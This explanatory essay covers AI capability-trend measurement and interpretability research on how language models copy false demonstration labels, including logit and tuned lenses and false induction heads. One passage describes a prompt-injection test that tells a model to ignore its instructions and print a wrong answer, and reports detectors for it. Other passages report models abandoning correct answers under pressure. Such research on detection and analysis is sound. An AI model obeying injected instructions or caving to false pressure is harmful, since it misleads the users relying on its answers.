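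The September trend predicted a best score of 168.0 for November 12, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 by then, and Hong reported soon afterwards that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. That score is about five months ahead of the trend but still just inside the top of the interval, so it is weak evidence of a further acceleration.

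Part of the gap may also come from Epoch refitting the ECI as new results come in, which can change the scores of old models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in the September data, but Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page that lists 173 as the best score of any model, gives it 152. Comparing a November score with a September forecast therefore makes the forecast look slightly less accurate than it was.

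Epoch now fits the index with a Bayesian model, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The equation is the same, but fitting it now produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best fit. The published score is the average of that range, and a 90% credible interval shows the uncertainty. To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustment to a common scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their fixed scores define the index's scale. The intervals for other models don't account for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

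### Did the models speed up, or did the tests change?

From 2024 onwards, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this could explain some of the apparent acceleration. If the index gave more weight to those skills just as reasoning models arrived, the new models' scores would rise faster than their general ability justified.

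The newer benchmarks also separate models more sharply, with slopes on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of benchmarks from before 2024. The equation includes a separate slope for each benchmark to allow for this. But the correction is reliable only if all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve, and real ones follow it only approximately.

METR's time horizons may have a similar problem. METR combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, which, according to the essay, separate models more sharply. The leading models moved from the first set to the second at about the time progress appears to speed up. If both measures start rising faster at the switch from easier to harder tests, their agreement is much weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems.

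The essay calls this explanation "far from conclusive". It fits the results from WeirdML, a single benchmark that needs no joining and shows no acceleration. WeirdML can cover a long period by itself because its slope is shallow. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on it, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with the same estimated difficulty. But the WeirdML results also fit Denain and Barry's explanation that companies have not trained models for such conditions. Telling the two explanations apart would require results from several years of models on other benchmarks with a similarly wide range, preferably outside mathematics and programming. Denain and Barry say the shortage of such benchmarks is what limits their analysis.

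For now, the evidence for faster progress in mathematics and programming is fairly good, though part of the measured speed-up may come from the tests. The evidence for a general acceleration is much weaker.

### Cost and the difficulty of building things

Capability scores also leave out cost. Ord argued that reasoning models create a lasting expense because they need so much computation every time they run. Denain replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, although benchmarks may exaggerate the fall because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found the same range for a given level of benchmark performance, and in September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that AI prices fall thirteenfold a year.

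A capability trend also doesn't show how hard a particular technology is to build. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho argue that people who predict nanotechnology or interstellar probes soon after AI automates its own research usually skip this question. They propose that researchers choose one technology, state their assumptions about the AI, and estimate the time or resources needed to develop that technology.

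## How language models process false demonstrations

At Berkeley, Denain also studied how answers form inside a model, whereas a benchmark score depends only on the final answers. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) asked why language models repeat mistakes from their prompts. For example, a programmer who gives a coding model badly written code is more likely to get badly written code back. The paper's models are now old and small. GPT-J, the main one, has 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest has 20 billion. Later researchers have found similar patterns in newer models, but they disagree about what the patterns mean.

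### Prompts with wrong examples

A few-shot prompt gives the model worked examples, called demonstrations, before the question. To classify film reviews, a user might write ten reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and then an eleventh with no label. The model continues the text, and the label it gives the highest probability is its answer.

Halawi and colleagues compared prompts in which every label was correct with prompts in which the labels were consistently swapped. With three or more classes, they rotated the labels so that, for example, every sport was labelled "animal" and every animal "plant". They used up to 40 demonstrations per prompt and tested 11 models, three of which had extra training to follow instructions, on 14 text-classification datasets. The tasks included detecting hate speech and judging the sentiment of financial news.

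Models often favour one label whatever the question, so the researchers adjusted for this. In tasks with two classes, they counted an answer as right if the probability of the correct label was above that label's median probability across the dataset. The accuracy figures below are therefore not ordinary percentages of correct answers.

With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J was 28 points less accurate with swapped labels than with correct ones. The loss was 15 points with random labels and 12 points when half the labels were correct. In tasks with more than two classes, GPT-J chose the specific wrong label given by the swap about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as with none, so the swapped labels did more than add random errors. However, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed substantially more examples to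 adopt flipped labels for financial news than to adopt a persona.

### Reading an answer from the middle of a model

These models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called a hidden state, which each layer adds to. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which works on each token separately. A head gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much information it takes from that token. After the last layer, an output step turns the final hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

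The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that output step early. If *h*(*ℓ*) is the hidden state of the prompt's last token after layer *ℓ*, the lens calculates

*logits*(*ℓ*) = *W* · LayerNorm(*h*(*ℓ*))

*W* is the model's own output matrix, and LayerNorm rescales the hidden state. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's real output. At an earlier layer, it gives the answer the model would produce if the later layers did nothing.

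In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and swapped labels. Then the two diverged at what Halawi and colleagues call a critical layer. Accuracy went on rising with correct labels and fell with swapped ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the split came between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. (They defined the split as the point where the gap first reached half its final size.)

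The researchers call this overthinking, because the model's intermediate layers give better answers than its final layer. They took the term from a 2018 paper by Kaya and colleagues. Researchers now also use it for a different problem, in which reasoning models write needlessly long reasoning before they answer. The models in the 2023 experiments wrote no reasoning, and their overthinking happened before they produced any words.

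To find out which parts of the late layers were responsible, Halawi and colleagues removed them separately. These are the average accuracies over the 14 datasets, with standard errors of about 1.5 points:

| Model and labels | Full model | No late layers | No late attention heads | No late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, swapped | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-J, correct | 65.5% | 64.0% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
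| GPT2-XL, swapped | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT2-XL, correct | 54.2% | 53.7% | 54.1% | 52.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, swapped | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |
| GPT-NeoX, correct | 61.7% | 62.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |

In GPT-J, removing everything after layer 16 raised accuracy by 10 points when the demonstrations had swapped labels and lowered it by only 1.5 points when the labels were correct. Removing only the late attention heads had nearly as large an effect, while removing only the late MLPs had almost none. This makes sense, since only attention can carry information from the demonstrations to the question.

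The effect was much weaker in GPT-NeoX, the largest of the models. Removing its late layers raised accuracy by less than a point, which could be chance, and removing only its late heads lowered accuracy slightly. The evidence against attention heads therefore comes mainly from GPT-J, with some support from GPT2-XL.

Overthinking itself was more widespread. Each of the 11 models had a layer at which stopping early beat the full model on at least 11 of 16 tasks (two of them toy tasks). But that layer differed between models, and choosing it after seeing the results would bias the comparison towards stopping early. The prompt's wording also mattered. Accuracy rose and then fell in only ten of the 15 formats the researchers tried for film reviews.

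### False induction heads

Halawi and colleagues then looked for the heads that copied the false labels. They started from a known type, the induction head. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head predicts B, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. The researchers suspected that some heads do this more loosely, matching examples of the same kind instead of identical words.

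"Overthinking the Truth" defines a false induction head as an attention head that attends mainly to the labels in the demonstrations, favours the labels of examples in the same class as the question, and makes the labels it attends to more likely. If a prompt labels tomatoes, garlic and kale as "sport" and then asks about beet, such a head attends to the three "sport" labels and makes the model more likely to answer "sport".

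A prefix-matching score measures the first two properties together:

*PM* = (attention to labels of same-class examples) − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of classes − 1)

Suppose there are three classes and the prompt reads "tomato: sport", "hockey: animal", "horse: plant", "beet:". A head might put 0.50 of its attention on tomato's label, 0.10 on hockey's, 0.06 on horse's and the rest on other words. Its score is 0.50 − (0.10 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.42. A head that puts 0.20 on each label scores 0.20 − 0.40 / 2 = 0, because it doesn't distinguish between the classes.

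The scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers. To test whether this correlation was causal, the researchers zeroed the outputs of the five GPT-J heads with the highest scores on a toy dataset, about 1% of the model's heads. This reduced the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels by an average of 38.9% across the 14 real datasets, while accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads had little effect and sometimes widened the gap.

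That average would be about 35% without one dataset, RTE, where removing the heads closed 95% of the gap. Removing them had less effect on other kinds of bad prompt, closing 31% of the gap when the labels were random and 15% when half of them were correct.

To check the third property, the researchers applied the logit lens to each head's output separately. On the toy dataset, the five heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random heads, the average difference was close to zero. The lens rescales each head's output before converting it to logits, so the 6.5 is better evidence of the direction of the heads' influence than of its size.

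### A better lens and a test on prompt injection

The logit lens does not work on every model. In BLOOM, a language model from 2022, its top reading in more than half the layers was often just the word the model had been given. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, proposed a correction. (Halawi and Steinhardt were among the co-authors, but Denain was not.) Their tuned lens first translates the hidden state into the form that the output step expects:

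*TunedLens*(*h*) = *LogitLens*(*Ah* + *b*)

The researchers trained a separate matrix *A* and vector *b* for each layer to make the reading match the model's final output as closely as possible. They used this lens to find overthinking in BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models, where the logit lens had failed.

They also used it to detect prompt injection, an attack that inserts hostile instructions into a model's input. They gave the model Pythia 12B nine sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without a line telling it to ignore its instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each question, they recorded how the probability of each possible answer changed from layer to layer. They then used a detector trained only on normal prompts to check for unusual patterns.

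The tuned lens detector separated normal from injected prompts almost perfectly on five of the nine tasks. But a simpler detector, using the hidden state at one middle layer, did just as well on those five, beat the tuned lens on two other tasks and lost on only one. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) later reproduced key published results on detecting prompt injection, using lenses that take much less compute to train.

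### Attention heads in newer models

Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, shows a similar pattern when other models give it wrong answers. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) showed it arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. It switched to that answer on 76% of the questions it got right without the arguments. Attention in layers 14 to 18 caused these switches, and the MLPs contributed almost nothing. Halawi and colleagues had put the critical layers of Llama-2-7B, which also has 32 layers, at 13 to 17. Kumarappan and Mujoo found the same weakness in models without instruction training, which fits the 2023 finding that such training made little difference to overthinking.

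Removing the responsible heads may not be a good fix. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums in which every answer was one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. After 16 examples, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 followed the new rule on 86% of questions. The researchers traced this to six heads that resemble false induction heads but carry a rule ("add one") instead of a label. Disabling these six heads returned the model to ordinary addition every time.

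The same heads also helped the model with simple ciphers and with arithmetic in base 8, where the user wants it to follow an unusual rule. Ye and colleagues therefore warn that removing such heads to make a model more truthful could damage useful abilities. Halawi and colleagues measured a small loss, but they would have missed this damage because they checked only ordinary classification with correct labels.

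A prompt with 40 consistently swapped labels, as in the original experiment, could come from a user who is mistaken or from one who wants the labels swapped, so a model that copies the pattern is not always making a mistake. Halawi and colleagues reasonably defend the set-up by arguing that people often make systematic errors, as when a programmer always uses the wrong name for a function.

Setting a head's output to zero can also mislead. Halawi and colleagues point out that if the output is normally far from zero, removing it gives the later layers an input unlike any they usually receive. They suggest replacing it with its average value. Ye and colleagues got the same result with both methods, but Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found that the method mattered in one case. In his main test, all eight demonstrations had the same wrong label, which cut accuracy to 12% or less in six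 models. Zeroing the two heads in Pythia-1B that most promoted the wrong label did not help. Replacing the outputs of four heads with their outputs from a prompt with balanced labels restored 88% of the correct answer's lost probability.

Liu also argues that false induction heads can't be the whole explanation. When he used five different nonsense words as labels, four models gave those words a combined 42% to 67% of the probability and almost none to the real answer. He concludes that the models must be choosing from the whole set of labels in the prompt, since there is no single false label to copy. The result rules out a head that copies one fixed word, but not heads that attend to several labels and promote them all, which the 2023 definition allows.

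### Does the model know the right answer?

Halawi and colleagues started from the conjecture that a model given false demonstrations has the right answer internally but outputs the wrong one. The logit lens gives better evidence for this than a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read an answer from hidden states, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. The logit lens needs no training and finds an answer only if it is in a form that the model's output step can read. Even so, *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the lens shows what information is present at a layer, which may differ from what the model uses.

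Another explanation is that the model learns new meanings for the labels, so that "Positive" stands for a bad review. If so, arbitrary labels should give the same results. The researchers tested this on film reviews by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". With false demonstrations, the middle layers beat chance for the real words but not for the letters, so the usual meaning of the labels matters, at least on this dataset. But the middle layers might represent the correct answer only in a weak sense, by reflecting the ordinary link between a glowing review and the word "Positive" before the demonstrations have had much influence.

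GPT-J's results also limit the claim. At layer 16, where stopping early was supposed to recover the right answer, its accuracy was 64.0% with correct labels and 47.7% with swapped ones. That difference is more than half of the final gap. Some of it may arise because correct examples improve accuracy, but the model had not always reached the right answer by that layer.

The newer studies disagree on this point. Liu reports that in Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens favoured the right answer almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, but never by layer 14. However, he scored only questions whose right answer was "dog", so a lens biased towards "dog" in those layers would give the same result. Belrose and colleagues had found that the logit lens is biased towards some words. The 2023 paper's adjusted accuracy guards against this bias.

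Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that when a user stated a wrong opinion before asking a question, no layer of Llama-3.1-8B formed a strong preference for the right answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo trained probes on the same model's hidden states when it faced no pressure from other models, then applied them to its hidden states under pressure. At the final layer, the probe found the right answer 19% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that the wrong answer had replaced the right one, at least in the form the probe could read.
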